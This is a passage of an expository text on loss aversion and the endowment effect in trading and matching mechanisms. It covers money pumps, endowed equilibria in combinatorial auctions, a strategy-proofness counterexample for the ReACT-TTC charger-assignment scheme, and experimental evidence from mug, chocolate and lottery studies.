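|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 3) for (2, 2) | 12 | −10 | 2 |
| (2, 2) for (3, 1) | 12 | −10 | 2 |
| (3, 1) for (1, 3) | −14 | 17 | 3 |

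Every exchange looks like an improvement, yet after three of them the person is back at the start. An exploiter could charge a small fee each time, which economists call a money pump. The cycle arises even though losses outweigh equal gains throughout the example, because diminishing sensitivity to losses overwhelms loss aversion. Losing two units of good 1 hurts hardly more than losing one (14 against 13), so one large loss weighs less than the small gains that preceded it.

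Munro and Sugden set out conditions that exclude such cycles. For any fixed reference point, the ranking of bundles must be complete, transitive, continuous and strictly convex (a mixture of two equally good bundles is better than either), and must favour more over less. Preferences must not jump when the reference point moves slightly. Another condition, weak acyclicity, rules out money pumps. It requires that if a person gets from x to y through a series of exchanges, each acceptable given what they hold at the time, they do not strictly prefer x once they hold y.

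A sum of value functions that are strictly concave for losses as well as gains satisfies all the conditions. The two-part linear form with intrinsic utility also rules out money pumps, though its indifference curves have straight segments. Intrinsic utility returns to its starting level over a complete cycle, so if its gains total D, its losses do too. Total gain-loss utility is then ηD − ηλD = −η(λ − 1)D. This is negative whenever λ exceeds 1, so at least one step makes the person worse off, and they will refuse it.

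### What counts as efficient

In the standard model, whether an allocation is Pareto efficient does not depend on what anyone held before. When people's rankings change with their holdings, the definition has to specify the holdings from which they judge the alternatives. Munro and Sugden use the holdings in the allocation being examined. An allocation is a reflexive Pareto optimum if, when people judge from their holdings in it, no feasible alternative is at least as good for everyone and better for someone. No further voluntary trade can take place at such an allocation.

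Munro and Sugden prove that trade converges to the set of reflexive Pareto optima under two assumptions. Each round of trade must benefit someone and harm nobody as long as gains are available, and the gains realised must not shrink to zero while larger ones remain. The theorem does not determine which optimum the traders reach. Ana holding the space and Ben holding it are both reflexive Pareto optima, although the total intrinsic value is £100 in one case and £130 in the other.

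A designer could instead judge trade by intrinsic values alone. Benkert (2022) does this in *Bilateral trade with loss-averse agents*, which adds loss aversion relative to expectations to Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite's 1983 model. In their model, a buyer and a seller each know only their own value, and no voluntary mechanism that runs without a subsidy can ensure trade whenever the buyer values the good more than the seller does. Benkert finds that this remains true under loss aversion. The mechanism that maximises revenue or gains from trade gives both parties full insurance against variation in payments and partial insurance against variation in whether they trade.

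### Prices for combinations of items

Reluctance to give things up can also help a market reach equilibrium. In an auction where bidders value combinations of items, a Walrasian equilibrium consists of a price for each item and an allocation in which every bidder gets the combination they most want at those prices and any unsold item has a price of zero. Such an equilibrium maximises the total value to bidders, but often none exists. The main class of valuations that guarantees one is gross substitutes, in which raising some prices never reduces demand for the other items. *Walrasian Equilibria in Markets with Small Demands* (2020) lists some special classes outside it.

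Suppose Ana and Ben value three items as follows:

| | x | y | z | x and y | x and z | y and z | all three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 4 | 4 | 6 | 8 | 7 | 7 | 8 |
| Ben | 4 | 6 | 4 | 7 | 8 | 7 | 8 |

Both valuations are submodular, meaning that v(S) + v(T) ≥ v(S ∪ T) + v(S ∩ T) for any two collections S and T. Equivalently, an item never adds more to a larger collection than to a smaller one contained in it. The highest total value is 13, which Ana and Ben reach if she gets x and z and he gets y. But no prices support this allocation:

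- Ana keeps x only if it costs at most 1, since it adds only 1 to z.
- She prefers x and z to x and y only if y costs at least 1 more than z.
- Ben prefers y to x and z only if y costs at least 2 less than x and z together, and so at least 1 less than z.

The last two requirements contradict each other. The only other way to reach 13 is the reverse allocation, which gives z to Ana and x and y to Ben, and it fails for the same reason.

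Babaioff, Dobzinski and Oren (2018), in *Combinatorial Auctions with Endowment Effect*, multiply the value of whatever a bidder owns by a factor α ≥ 1. For a bidder who owns S, the value of a collection T becomes

v(T) + (α − 1)v(S ∩ T)

An endowed equilibrium is a Walrasian equilibrium for these adjusted values, which treat each bidder as already owning what the equilibrium gives them. In the example with α = 2, prices of 1 for x, 6 for y and 3 for z support the allocation. Ana's adjusted value for x and z is 14 and she pays 4, so her surplus is 10. Her best alternative, z alone, would leave her 9. Ben's surplus from y is 6, and no other collection gives him more. An α of 1.2 would be enough to support the allocation, at prices of 1.2, 2.4 and 2 respectively.

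Babaioff and colleagues prove that when valuations are submodular, every α of at least 2 supports any local optimum, an allocation that assigns every item and whose total value cannot rise if one item moves to another bidder. Each item is priced at the value it adds to its owner's other items. At these prices, the owner's extra attachment to the items is enough to justify keeping them, and local optimality ensures that no one wants more. The smallest α that works for every submodular market lies between 1.5 and 2.

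The drawback is that inefficient allocations can now be stable. A local optimum need not be the best allocation overall, and an endowed equilibrium is guaranteed only to achieve at least 1/α of the highest possible total, measured in the original values. Local optima can also be hard to find. Even with two bidders, an algorithm that queries the value of one collection at a time may need exponentially many queries.

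In this model, the owner of a single item will sell it for no less than αv, and a non-owner will pay at most v, so α corresponds to k when buyers do not feel outlays as losses. With η = 1 and λ = 2, α is 1.5, which is below the level at which the theorem guarantees an equilibrium, although Babaioff and colleagues judge that it was about 2 in the mug experiments. The model also depends on bidders feeling attached to items they are only about to buy, and Babaioff and colleagues leave open how attached people become to items an auction assigns to them provisionally. They note that the same formula could describe ordinary moving costs, such as a shop's spending on advertising a new location, without any psychological bias.

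No fixed α works for XOS valuations, a wider class in which a collection's value is the highest total that any of several additive price lists assigns to it. Ezra, Feldman and Friedler (2019), in *A General Framework for Endowment Effects in Combinatorial Markets*, trace this failure to the formula. When α is 2 and Ana owns x and z, her additional loss from giving up x is 1, the amount x adds to z. Under their alternative, Absolute Loss, her additional loss is 4, the value of x on its own, as if she did not still have z. With this effect or any stronger one, every optimal allocation in an XOS market has prices that support it. Every equilibrium under Absolute Loss also achieves at least half the highest possible total value.

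Ezra and colleagues also show that if the seller may pack items into indivisible bundles, and ownership at least doubles the value of what a bidder holds, prices for the bundles can support an optimal allocation under any valuations. Without bundling, an equilibrium is not guaranteed when valuations are subadditive, meaning that two collections together are worth no more than the sum of their separate values. This is true even if the endowment effect multiplies values by a factor on the order of √m, where m is the number of items.

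## Scoring a reassignment against the endowment, and when the score changes the outcome

Mechanisms such as TTC use the agents' rankings and involve no money. A designer can give the result a prospect-theoretic score, but the score may describe how satisfied the agents are without affecting what any of them receives.

Satpathy, Khanda and colleagues (2026), in *ReACT-TTC*, apply such a score to electric vehicle charging. A controller recommends a charger to each driver, but some refuse. The paper cites studies in which 25 to 50 per cent of drivers diverted from the recommended charger because of prices or queues. ReACT-TTC lets compliant drivers keep their chargers and has the others exchange theirs through an extended version of TTC. For a driver who refuses, the rejected charger still serves as the endowment and reference point.

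### From ranks to scores

Each driver ranks the n chargers they could feasibly use. ReACT-TTC turns a place in this ranking into a score in four steps:

1. The charger in place k gets a linear score of (n − k)/(n − 1), so the first choice scores 1 and the last scores 0.
2. Subtracting the endowment's linear score gives the gain.
3. Dividing by the largest gain open to the driver, which is 1 minus the endowment's linear score, puts the result between 0 and 1.
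4. Raising the result to a power α, above 0 and at most 1, adds diminishing sensitivity.

Suppose a driver ranks four chargers and holds the third. The linear scores are 1, 0.67, 0.33 and 0. Moving to the second choice gains 0.33 out of a possible 0.67, so the driver scores 0.5 if α = 1 and 0.71 if α = 0.5.

The number of chargers cancels out of this calculation. If the endowment is in place e, the score for receiving the charger in place k is

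((e − k)/(e − 1))ᵅ

which is the fraction of the possible climb that the driver completed, raised to the power α. With α = 0.5, the value in Satpathy and colleagues' worked examples, the scores are:

| Rank of endowment | Receives 1st choice | Receives 2nd | Receives 3rd | Receives 4th |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2nd | 1 | 0 | – | – |
| 3rd | 1 | 0.71 | 0 | – |
| 4th | 1 | 0.82 | 0.58 | 0 |

The curvature gives more weight to improvements near the bottom of a ranking, although Satpathy and colleagues justify it by arguing that improvements near the top matter more. For a driver who starts with the fourth choice, moving up to the third adds 0.58, while moving from the second to the first adds only 0.18. A power above 1 would produce the pattern they describe, but prospect theory rules out such a power for gains.

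If a driver already holds their first choice, e is 1 and the formula gives zero divided by zero, so their score has to be chosen arbitrarily. A driver who has refused a charger will seldom rank it first, but when one does, any total or average that includes them depends on the score chosen.

### Why the ranking does not change

Suppose an agent receives one outcome for certain, its reference point r stays the same whatever it receives, and a single score s(x) summarises each outcome. Let v be any strictly increasing function of gains and losses. Then for any two outcomes x and y,

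s(x) > s(y) ⟺ s(x) − s(r) > s(y) − s(r) ⟺ v(s(x) − s(r)) > v(s(y) − s(r))

The first step subtracts the same number from both sides, and the second holds because v is increasing. The agent therefore ranks outcomes the same way by v as by s, even if v bends or has a corner at zero, and whether λ is 2 or 200. Dividing by the largest possible gain also preserves the ranking, because that gain is a positive constant for each agent. So does adding intrinsic utility, because the sum of two increasing functions is increasing. This is why Carla ranked the flats A, B, C whichever one she lived in.

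TTC uses only the rankings. If the rankings are the same, each agent points to the same owner in every round, the same cycles form, and everyone receives the same thing. Any other mechanism that takes only rankings as input also gives the same result. Individual rationality, Pareto efficiency, the core and strategy-proofness are defined only by rankings, so they don't change either. A designer who assumes the standard model and one who assumes prospect theory will therefore choose the same assignment and can prove the same things about it.

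Individual rationality also removes λ from the score. No driver ends up with a charger they rank below their endowment, so the gain in step 2 is never negative. Satpathy and colleagues start from the full value function, which has a separate branch for losses, and drop that branch for this reason. The only parts of prospect theory left in their score are the subtraction of the reference point and the curve for gains.

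The reference point can also affect the result through payments. *Fair Allocation of Improvements* (Klein Elmalem, Gonen and Segal-Halevi, 2025) studies urban renewal projects in which a developer demolishes a building and gives its owners flats in a new one. It assumes that each owner judges the outcome by the value of the new flat, minus the value of the old one, plus any payment. One of its mechanisms chooses the assignment that maximises the total value of the new flats, then sets payments that compensate owners whose improvement falls short of a proportional share.

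The value an owner puts on their old flat is a constant, like s(r) above, so it cannot change who gets which new flat, but it does change the payments. Under Klein Elmalem and colleagues' formula, with n owners, an owner who overstates their old flat's value by x receives an extra ((n − 1)/n)²x. With ten owners, an owner who overstates the value by £10,000 gains £8,100 at no risk.

Their remedy is to ask owners what they would pay for characteristics, such as a balcony or a high floor, rather than for whole flats. An owner who exaggerates the value of a high floor because their old flat was on one may then receive a new high-floor flat for more than it is worth to them. Klein Elmalem and colleagues prove that if owners do not yet know the characteristics of the new flats, they have no safe manipulation, which is a misreport that sometimes helps the owner and never hurts them.

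### Gains and losses attribute by attribute

The invariance argument fails if agents count gains and losses separately for each attribute. Consider two drivers at the same depot and two chargers. Charger F is fast, at 150 kilowatts, but 6 kilometres away. Charger N delivers 50 kilowatts and is 1 kilometre away. Dina holds N and Emil holds F, and their intrinsic utilities are:

| | Value of 100 kW more | Value of being 5 km nearer |
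|---|---|---|
| Dina (holds N) | 12 | 10 |
| Emil (holds F) | 10 | 12 |

In the standard model each driver would gain 2 by swapping, so TTC swaps them. The same happens if the drivers apply gain-loss utility to a single overall score, since with η = 1 the gain of 2 counts as 4.

If Dina and Emil now apply gain-loss utility to speed and distance separately, with η = 1 and λ = 2, each unit gained counts 2 and each unit lost counts 3, including intrinsic utility. For Dina, the swap is worth 2 × 12 − 3 × 10 = −6. For Emil, the gain in distance and the loss of speed also total −6. Both now rank their own charger first, so TTC leaves the assignment unchanged. Had Dina started with F and Emil with N, they would have kept them under either model. The final assignment therefore depends on the initial one, as it did with Ana and Ben's parking space, although no money is involved here.

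The swap is individually rational in the standard model because it leaves no driver with a net loss, but each driver still loses on one attribute, so λ matters again. When two chargers each have one advantage, the endowment can reverse a driver's ranking of them if the ratio of the two advantages lies between 1/k and k, here 0.67 and 1.5. If one charger is both faster and nearer, a driver prefers it from any starting point.

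An endowment can also reverse the ranking of two options that the agent does not hold. Dina values a kilowatt at 0.12 and a kilometre at 2, so in the standard model she prefers F to N from any starting point. If she holds a charger as fast as F but 9 kilometres away, moving to F brings her nearer without losing speed and is worth 12, while moving to N loses her 100 kilowatts and is worth −4. If she holds a charger as near as N that delivers only 30 kilowatts, N is worth 4.8 and F is worth −1.2. Under TTC she would point to F's owner in the first case and N's owner in the second. Tversky and Kahneman designed their 1991 theory to explain reversals of this kind.

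These effects enter a mechanism through the rankings. ReACT-TTC takes each driver's ranking as given and builds the score from it, so attribute-level loss aversion affects the score only if the ranking already reflects it. Satpathy and colleagues also allow a system to compute the rankings itself from factors such as detour and charging time. Such a system would need to account for each driver's endowment. Otherwise it would make Dina and Emil swap, and both would object.

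People sometimes compare their gains with others' attribute by attribute. In a court case that Klein Elmalem and colleagues describe, an owner complained that her new flat was only 19 square metres larger and 1.5 floors higher than her old one, while other owners had gained 23 square metres and two floors. The judges rejected the claims, reasoning that owners who started with different flats were not equals.

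Kahneman (1991) reports an experiment, with O'Curry and Lovallo, that looked for loss aversion in a single attribute, chocolate quality, among 76 Berkeley students. Sellers received a Toblerone and stated how much money they would need to swap it for a cheap chocolate-flavoured bar. Buyers received the cheap bar and stated how much they would pay to swap it for the Toblerone. Choosers received neither and chose between the Toblerone and the cheap bar plus money. The median amounts were $1.00 for sellers, $0.70 for choosers and $0.50 for buyers.

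Every seller would still have had some chocolate after the exchange, so the gap between sellers and choosers suggests an aversion to losing quality. Kahneman also concluded that loss aversion for money played no major part, since choosers and buyers did not differ significantly. However, the medians do not support that conclusion. The sellers' median is 1.43 times the choosers', and the choosers' median is 1.40 times the buyers'. These ratios are nearly equal, as Koszegi and Rabin's model predicts.

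In a second study, 18 business students who regularly bought beer chose from a list of 25 beers at hypothetical prices. When all prices fell by 30 per cent, the quality of the chosen beer, which the students rated on a nine-point scale, rose by an average of 1.89 points. When all prices rose by 30 per cent, it fell by only 0.83. Loss aversion for quality would produce this asymmetry, though the sample was small and nobody actually bought beer. *Reference dependence, loss aversion and brand choice* uses supermarket records of actual purchases. Its model, which compares brands with a reference point on several attributes, predicts purchases better than a standard model, and its estimates show significant loss aversion.

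The evidence from housing is weaker. Klein Elmalem and colleagues asked 45 owners what percentage various characteristics added to a flat's price, and tested whether owners who had a characteristic valued it more. Only a few differences were statistically significant, and they did not all point the same way. Owners with a view valued a view about 13 percentage points more than other owners did, but owners on high floors valued a high floor about 11 points less. With around twenty characteristics, one significant difference would be likely by chance. Klein Elmalem and colleagues reported no evidence of an endowment effect, but noted that the sample may have been too small to detect one. The owners had also chosen their flats, so those who had a characteristic should have valued it more even without an endowment effect.

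### Where the score acts in ReACT-TTC

ReACT-TTC's score can affect the result as well as describe it, because chargers can have several places and TTC needs an extra rule to handle them. In ordinary TTC, each agent points to one owner, so no agent can belong to two cycles. In ReACT-TTC, an agent whose favourite charger has two holders points to both, so two cycles can share an agent. Only one of those cycles can go ahead, and ReACT-TTC uses the score to choose between them.

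Take four agents and three chargers. Charger r2 has two places, and r1 and r3 have one each.

| Agent | Holds | Ranking |
|---|---|---|
| a1 | r1 | r3, r2, r1 |
| a2 | r2 | r1, r2, r3 |
| a3 | r3 | r2, r1, r3 |
| a4 | r2 | r3, r1, r2 |

Agents a1 and a4 both point to a3, who holds r3. Agent a2 points to a1. Agent a3 wants r2 and so points to both a2 and a4. This creates two cycles:

- In the short cycle, a3 and a4 swap. Agent a3 gets r2 and a4 gets r3.
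- In the long cycle, a1 gets r3, a3 gets r2 and a2 gets r1.

Agent a3 gets r2 either way, but a1 and a4 cannot both have r3. For each, ReACT-TTC calculates δ, the score of the charger the agent is pointing to minus the score of its next choice. The cycle whose agent has the larger δ goes first, on the reasoning that this agent would lose more by settling for its next choice. When cycles share several agents, ReACT-TTC adds up the δ values. The algorithm's formal listing sums over the shared agents themselves, but Satpathy and colleagues' worked examples use the agents that point to them, as in the calculation above.

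Both a1 and a4 hold their third choice. Their first choice scores 1 and their second scores 0.71, so δ is 0.29 for each and the two cycles tie.

The total score depends on which cycle goes first. If the short cycle goes first, a1 and a2 then swap, which gives a1 its second choice and everyone else their first, for a total of 3.71. If the long cycle goes first, a4 is left with r2 and the total is 3. The δ rule does not capture this difference because it counts an agent who loses out as getting its next choice. That is correct for a1, but a4's next choice is r1, which a2 takes in the long cycle. Satpathy and colleagues present δ as a local heuristic and leave the best order of cycles as an open problem.

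The power α has less influence than the formula suggests. For an agent pointing to its first choice, δ is 1 if its endowment is its second choice, 1 − 0.5ᵅ if it is its third, and smaller still if it is its fourth. This order is the same for every α, so α cannot affect a contest between two such agents. It can change the result when ReACT-TTC adds up several δ values. Three agents who each hold their third choice have a combined δ of 1.5 when α = 1, so they beat a single agent who holds its second choice and has a δ of 1. When α = 0.5, their combined δ is 0.88, so they lose.

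The score has a similar role when a charger has a vacant place. Ordinary TTC cannot assign that place because nobody owns it, so ReACT-TTC gives it a virtual owner, who points to nobody. A chain of agents may then lead to the vacancy, each pointing to the next. ReACT-TTC closes the chain into a cycle, so the last agent takes the vacant place, every other agent takes the place of the agent it points to, and the first agent's old place becomes free. If several chains lead to the same vacancy, δ again determines which goes first.

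### A profitable misreport

Satpathy and colleagues state that ReACT-TTC is strategy-proof. The four-agent example is a counterexample, because δ depends on the rankings the agents report.

Suppose the tie goes to the short cycle, so a1 receives r2, its second choice. If a1 instead reports the ranking r3, r1, r2, its endowment moves up to second place. Its next choice then scores 0, its δ rises from 0.29 to 1, and the long cycle goes first, which gives a1 its true first choice, r3.

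If the tie goes to the long cycle, a4 keeps r2, its last choice. By reporting r3, r2, r1, it too raises its δ to 1 and gets r3.

| a1 reports | a4 reports | δ of a1 | δ of a4 | a1 and a4 receive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| truth | truth | 0.29 | 0.29 | r3 and r2, or r2 and r3 |
| r3, r1, r2 | truth | 1 | 0.29 | r3 and r2 |
| truth | r3, r2, r1 | 0.29 | 1 | r2 and r3 |
| r3, r1, r2 | r3, r2, r1 | 1 | 1 | r3 and r2, or r1 and r3 |

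Whichever agent loses the tie can therefore gain by misreporting. Breaking the tie at random does not prevent this, because a1 could misreport to turn an even chance of r3 into a certainty. Changing α does not prevent it either, because an agent that truly holds its third choice has a δ below 1 and can always raise it to 1 by misreporting.

The last row also shows that if both agents misreport and the short cycle is selected, a1 keeps r1 and a2 keeps r2, although each would rather have the other's charger. ReACT-TTC never makes this swap because a1 has claimed to prefer r1. Under the true rankings, the total score is 2 instead of 3.71.

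The proof mishandles overlapping cycles. Satpathy and colleagues compare a run in which an agent tells the truth with one in which it misreports, and examine the first round in which the assignments differ. They assume that any cycle without this agent would go ahead in both runs. That is true in ordinary TTC, but here a1's report can stop the short cycle, which does not contain a1, by causing the long cycle to go first and remove a3.

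Neither misreport is safe in Klein Elmalem and colleagues' sense. If another agent takes r3 anyway, a1 may miss a place it wanted at r2 because it ranked its own charger above r2. To benefit from misreporting, a1 needs some idea of how the others will rank the chargers. But strategy-proofness requires that a misreport never benefit the agent, whatever the others report.

Agents can share a charger without creating this problem. In *Shapley-Scarf Markets with Objective Indifferences*, Sandholtz and Tai (2025) study markets in which some items are identical copies. Every agent is indifferent between copies of the same type and strictly ranks the different types. A list of owners for each agent, fixed before anyone reports a ranking, determines which copy that agent points to. Sandholtz and Tai prove that TTC is then Pareto efficient and group strategy-proof, meaning that no group can misreport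 so that one member gains and none loses.

In the example, the designer could decide in advance that a3 will point to a2 before a4. The long cycle then forms whatever a4 reports, and a4 keeps r2. If the list puts a4 first, a4 gets r3 whatever a1 reports. Either a1 or a4 is still unlucky, but neither can change that by reporting differently. With the list fixed, however, the designer cannot use the reports to pick the cycle with the higher total.

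Sandholtz and Tai's result requires every driver to regard the places at a charger as interchangeable. If some drivers prefer one of the two places and others are indifferent, TTC with a fixed list can leave mutually acceptable improvements unmade. Their model also gives every item an owner, so it does not cover vacant places.

Klaus (2026), in *On the difficulty of characterizing top trading cycles with identical houses*, proves that Ma's uniqueness theorem for TTC does not extend to markets with identical copies. In an example with three owners of one type of house and two of another, she constructs a different rule that is individually rational, Pareto efficient and group strategy-proof. A designer therefore has some freedom in choosing among cycles and is not limited to fixed lists, but a rule that rewards agents for ranking their endowment second does not meet all three conditions.

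Klaus explains that proofs of Ma's theorem rely on reports in which an agent ranks its own house second, just below the house it receives. Ana's false ranking of the three flats also had this form, but it worked through individual rationality, whereas a1 and a4 use the score to move their cycle forward.

### The simulations

Satpathy and colleagues tested ReACT-TTC on locations and travel times from a delivery network in Beijing. They compared it with three existing methods of matching vehicles to chargers, one of them in two versions, and report that it improved user satisfaction by at least 43 per cent. When each charger had two places, ReACT-TTC had the highest total satisfaction score and the lowest sum of ranks, so drivers tended to receive chargers they ranked higher.

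The simulations, however, used randomly generated preferences for the drivers, so they measure how well each method serves a given set of rankings but provide no evidence about whether the score matches what drivers feel. The existing methods are also designed for other goals, such as shorter detours and lower charging costs, so a mechanism that starts from the drivers' own rankings has an advantage on this measure.

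With one place at each charger, however, ReACT-TTC was about level with both versions of one rival on the sum of ranks, but those two and another rival had higher total satisfaction scores. Satpathy and colleagues give two reasons. First, TTC finds mutually acceptable trades and does not maximise the total score. Second, the rival methods can leave a driver worse off than the endowment, and the comparison counted every such loss as zero.

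Counting losses as zero can reverse a comparison. Suppose two drivers each rank three chargers and hold their second choice, and a rival method moves one up to first and the other down to third. The first driver scores 1 and the second scores 0, so the total is 1, compared with 0 if both stay put. Under the full value function, with the 1992 estimate of 2.25 for λ and the loss divided by the same largest possible gain, the second driver scores −2.25 and the total becomes −1.25. Leaving λ out does not affect the score of a mechanism that never imposes losses, but it favours rivals that do. On the full prospect-theoretic measure, the 43 per cent figure may therefore understate ReACT-TTC's advantage, and its deficit with one place at each charger might shrink or disappear.

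## Experiments on ownership and trade

Random preferences, like those of ReACT-TTC's simulated drivers, cannot show whether owning a thing changes how much a person wants it. Kahneman, Knetsch and Thaler (1990), in *Experimental Tests of the Endowment Effect and the Coase Theorem*, tested this in experiments with more than 700 people. They ran the kind of market described earlier, in which a random half of the group receives mugs and the standard model predicts that half the owners will sell.

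### Tokens, mugs and pens

Low trade in mugs would prove little by itself, because participants might misread the forms, bargain out of habit or find trading too much trouble. Kahneman and colleagues therefore began with markets in tokens. They privately told each participant what a token was worth to them, between $0.25 and $8.75, and promised to redeem it for that sum. Nobody had a reason to refuse more than a token's redemption value, so the volume of token trade showed how well the market worked.

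In experiment 1, 44 Cornell students took part in three token markets, four mug markets and four pen markets. On a list of prices, owners marked those at which they would sell and the others marked those at which they would buy. The experimenters then announced the price at which supply met demand and the number of trades, so students could learn from earlier rounds. For mugs and for pens, they afterwards picked one of the four rounds at random and carried out only that round's trades.

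| Object | Expected trades per round | Actual trades, round by round | Actual as share of expected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens | 11 | 12, 11, 10 | 1.00 |
| Mugs | 11 | 4, 1, 2, 2 | 0.20 |
| Pens | 11 | 4, 5, 4, 5 | 0.41 |

The median owner asked more than twice what the median buyer offered, for mugs and pens alike, and trade did not grow from round to round. The students wanted the mugs, which cost $6 in the university bookstore, and no owner would sell for less than $2.25. Three more experiments, with mugs, pens and cardboard binoculars, followed the same pattern. Across all four experiments, trade in tokens reached 91 per cent of the predicted level, and trade in goods reached 31 per cent.

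One weakness of this design is that participants who value the good at close to the market price might misstate their value in the hope of moving the price. Franciosi, Kujal and colleagues (1996) point out in *Experimental tests of the endowment effect* that this temptation could be stronger with mugs than with tokens, because participants don't know what a mug is worth to other people.

In Experiment 5, Kahneman and colleagues removed the incentive to misstate values by drawing the price at random after 59 students had marked their choices, a method known as the Becker–DeGroot–Marschak mechanism. An owner who would be happy with $4 but asks for $6 gains nothing by doing so, and misses a good sale if the draw is $5. The median seller still asked $5.75 and the median buyer offered $2.25. The students' answers implied six trades, compared with 14.5 expected.

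### Sellers, choosers and buyers

Experiments 6 and 7 added choosers, who owned no mug and chose between receiving one and receiving money. Their answers rule out an effect of sellers being richer. They can also be used to test Koszegi and Rabin's prediction that sellers' prices are k times choosers' prices, and choosers' prices are k times buyers' prices. If so, the choosers' price should be the geometric mean of the sellers' and buyers' prices.

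Franciosi and colleagues later repeated the three-group comparison at the University of Arizona without the words "buy" and "sell", because those words might prompt people to haggle. Every participant chose between a mug and various amounts of money, from one of the three starting positions. The table gives medians for the two original experiments and means for the Arizona experiment.

| | Sellers | Choosers | Buyers | Sellers ÷ choosers | Choosers ÷ buyers | Choosers' price if the ratios were equal |
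|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experiment 6 | $7.12 | $3.12 | $2.87 | 2.28 | 1.09 | $4.52 |
| Experiment 7 | $7.00 | $3.50 | $2.00 | 2.00 | 1.75 | $3.74 |
| Arizona | $5.36 | $3.88 | $2.19 | 1.38 | 1.77 | $3.43 |

Experiment 6 violates the prediction. Choosers valued the mug at barely more than buyers would pay, as if spending money did not count as a loss. Experiment 7 comes close to equality, and its prices fit a k of about 1.87, which means a λ of about 2.7 if η = 1. Kahneman and colleagues concluded from both experiments that low trade came mainly from reluctance to sell. This fits experiment 6, but in experiment 7 reluctance to buy was almost as strong.

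The two experiments used the same design, except that the mugs in experiment 7 still had their price tags and the students came from a different university. The experiments had 77 and 117 participants, each split into three groups, so chance could also explain part of the difference. At Arizona the order was reversed, and the gap between choosers and buyers was the larger one. These results do not establish that loss aversion is equally strong for goods and money, but they do not consistently support the view that people feel no loss when they spend.

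Neutral wording seems to have narrowed the overall gap. Franciosi and colleagues calculated that sellers' mean asking price was 3.61 times buyers' mean offer in experiments 6 and 7 combined. The ratio at Arizona was 2.45, and the differences between all three groups remained statistically significant. Franciosi and colleagues caution that the participants and experimenters also differed, so they could not attribute the whole change to the wording.

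Franciosi and colleagues also tried a market better suited to finding trades. Twelve sellers each had a mug and twelve buyers each had $9.99. Traders could revise their bids and offers for four or six minutes, and could see the best unmatched bid and offer on screen. All had first practised for ten or twelve rounds with assigned values. In the eleven mug markets they tabulate, 45 mugs changed hands, 68 per cent of the 66 that the standard theory predicted. That is more than twice the share in the 1990 markets.

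Franciosi and colleagues also caution against comparing only average prices. Trade depends on the few people whose values lie near the market price. If the sellers among them ask slightly more and the buyers offer slightly less, much of the trade can disappear while the averages hardly change. A statistically insignificant gap between WTA and WTP can therefore accompany a large loss of trade.

### Bargaining and direct exchange

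The Coase theorem relies on negotiation, which a market with a posted price doesn't allow. In experiment 8, Kahneman and colleagues put students into 35 pairs, and each pair played Nim, a simple game. The winner received a 400-gram bar of Swiss chocolate. The loser received a ticket that the experimenter would redeem for $3 from the loser or $5 from the winner. The pairs could bargain for as long as they liked.

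Twenty-nine of the 35 tickets were sold, at an average price of $4.09. The pairs then bargained over the chocolate in the same way. If owning it made no difference, the loser of the game would have valued it more in about half the pairs, so 17.5 bars should have been sold, but only seven were. The ticket deals had left the potential chocolate buyers with $3.14 more than their partners on average, which should have made trade easier. The result was similar among the 29 pairs who had traded tickets, with six sales against 14.5 expected.

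The chocolate in this experiment was a prize, and the winners might have valued it as a trophy. *The Endowment Effect and Evidence of Nonreversible Indifference Curves* (Knetsch, 1989) reports an earlier experiment that avoided this problem by giving everyone in a class the same item. One class received mugs and another received 400-gram chocolate bars. After filling in a questionnaire, the students could exchange one for the other. They only had to hold up a coloured paper marked "trade", and an experimenter brought the other item at once. A third class started with neither item and chose between them.

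| Started with | Students | Left with a mug | Left with chocolate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mug | 76 | 89% | 11% |
| Chocolate | 87 | 10% | 90% |
| Neither | 55 | 56% | 44% |

No money was involved and no group was richer than another, so neither income nor haggling can explain the difference. The gain-loss model can explain it, but only if tastes were fairly similar. As with Dina's and Emil's chargers, the starting position matters only if neither item is worth more than k times as much as the other. If the classes had similar tastes, about 79 per cent of students (89 minus 10) must have valued the two items within a factor of k of each other.

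With k = 1.5, that is a lot of near-ties. In a separate class, Kahneman and colleagues found that values for the same kind of chocolate bar ranged from $0.50 to $8. Some students may have kept what they were given because they had no strong preference, or because they felt awkward returning a gift in front of the class. The exchange shows that the starting position had a large effect, but loss aversion need not explain all of it.

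Knetsch also ran a version with money, in which 41 students received two smaller chocolate bars and 39 received two dollars. Those who started with chocolate valued a bar at $1.83 on average, and those who started with money valued it at $0.90. The ratio is about 2.0, so k would be about 1.4 if loss aversion applies on both sides. Before this test, Knetsch used a ticket with a known value to check that students understood the pricing method. He stopped the session in any group where more than a quarter gave the wrong answer.

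### Misconceptions and procedures

Plott and Zeiler (2005), in *The Willingness to Pay/Willingness to Accept Gap, the "Endowment Effect," Subject Misconceptions*, argued that such checks were not enough. Experimenters had used anonymity, training, practice rounds and different pricing methods to guard against misunderstanding, but seldom all together. Plott and Zeiler combined these precautions. Participants trained extensively in a modified version of the random-price method, practised it for real money on lotteries, and then priced a mug. Sellers' prices were not significantly higher than buyers'.

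The result is hard for loss aversion to explain, since the sellers still owned their mugs and the buyers did not. But Isoni, Loomes and Sugden (2011) pointed out that the same study's unpublished lottery data contained a significant and persistent gap. They then ran a new experiment with similar procedures and again found a gap for lotteries but not for mugs. Training in the pricing method cannot by itself explain this difference.

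Plott and Zeiler (2010) replied in *Endowment effect theory, subject misconceptions and enhancement effect theory* that the lotteries were only training and that the answers showed confusion. Four of the lotteries always paid the same sum, such as 20 pence, so the right price was that sum. On average, about 23 per cent of Isoni and colleagues' participants priced these lotteries wrongly, compared with 3.4 per cent of Plott and Zeiler's.

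The risky lotteries produced another odd pattern in Isoni and colleagues' data:

| | Priced at or above the top prize | Priced at or below the bottom prize |
|---|---|---|
| Sellers' answers | 7.3% | 1.8% |
| Buyers' answers | 3.8% | 14.0% |

Plott and Zeiler suggest that being asked for a selling price makes people expect the top prize, and being asked for a buying price makes them expect the bottom one. Sellers and buyers would then have different beliefs about the lottery, and a gap between their prices would not be evidence of loss aversion. However, loss aversion also raises selling prices and lowers buying prices. Plott and Zeiler acknowledge that a kink at the reference point might be consistent with the data, although in some cases it would have to be extreme. Most answers lay strictly between the two prizes, so the remaining answers show that some participants were confused, but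 not that confusion caused the gap.

The errors on the sure payments also weaken the original argument. If misunderstanding the pricing method creates the mug gap, a gap would be likely in a group where nearly a quarter mispriced a fixed sum, yet Isoni and colleagues found none. This evidence is not decisive, because later practice may have corrected the errors before some participants priced the mug.

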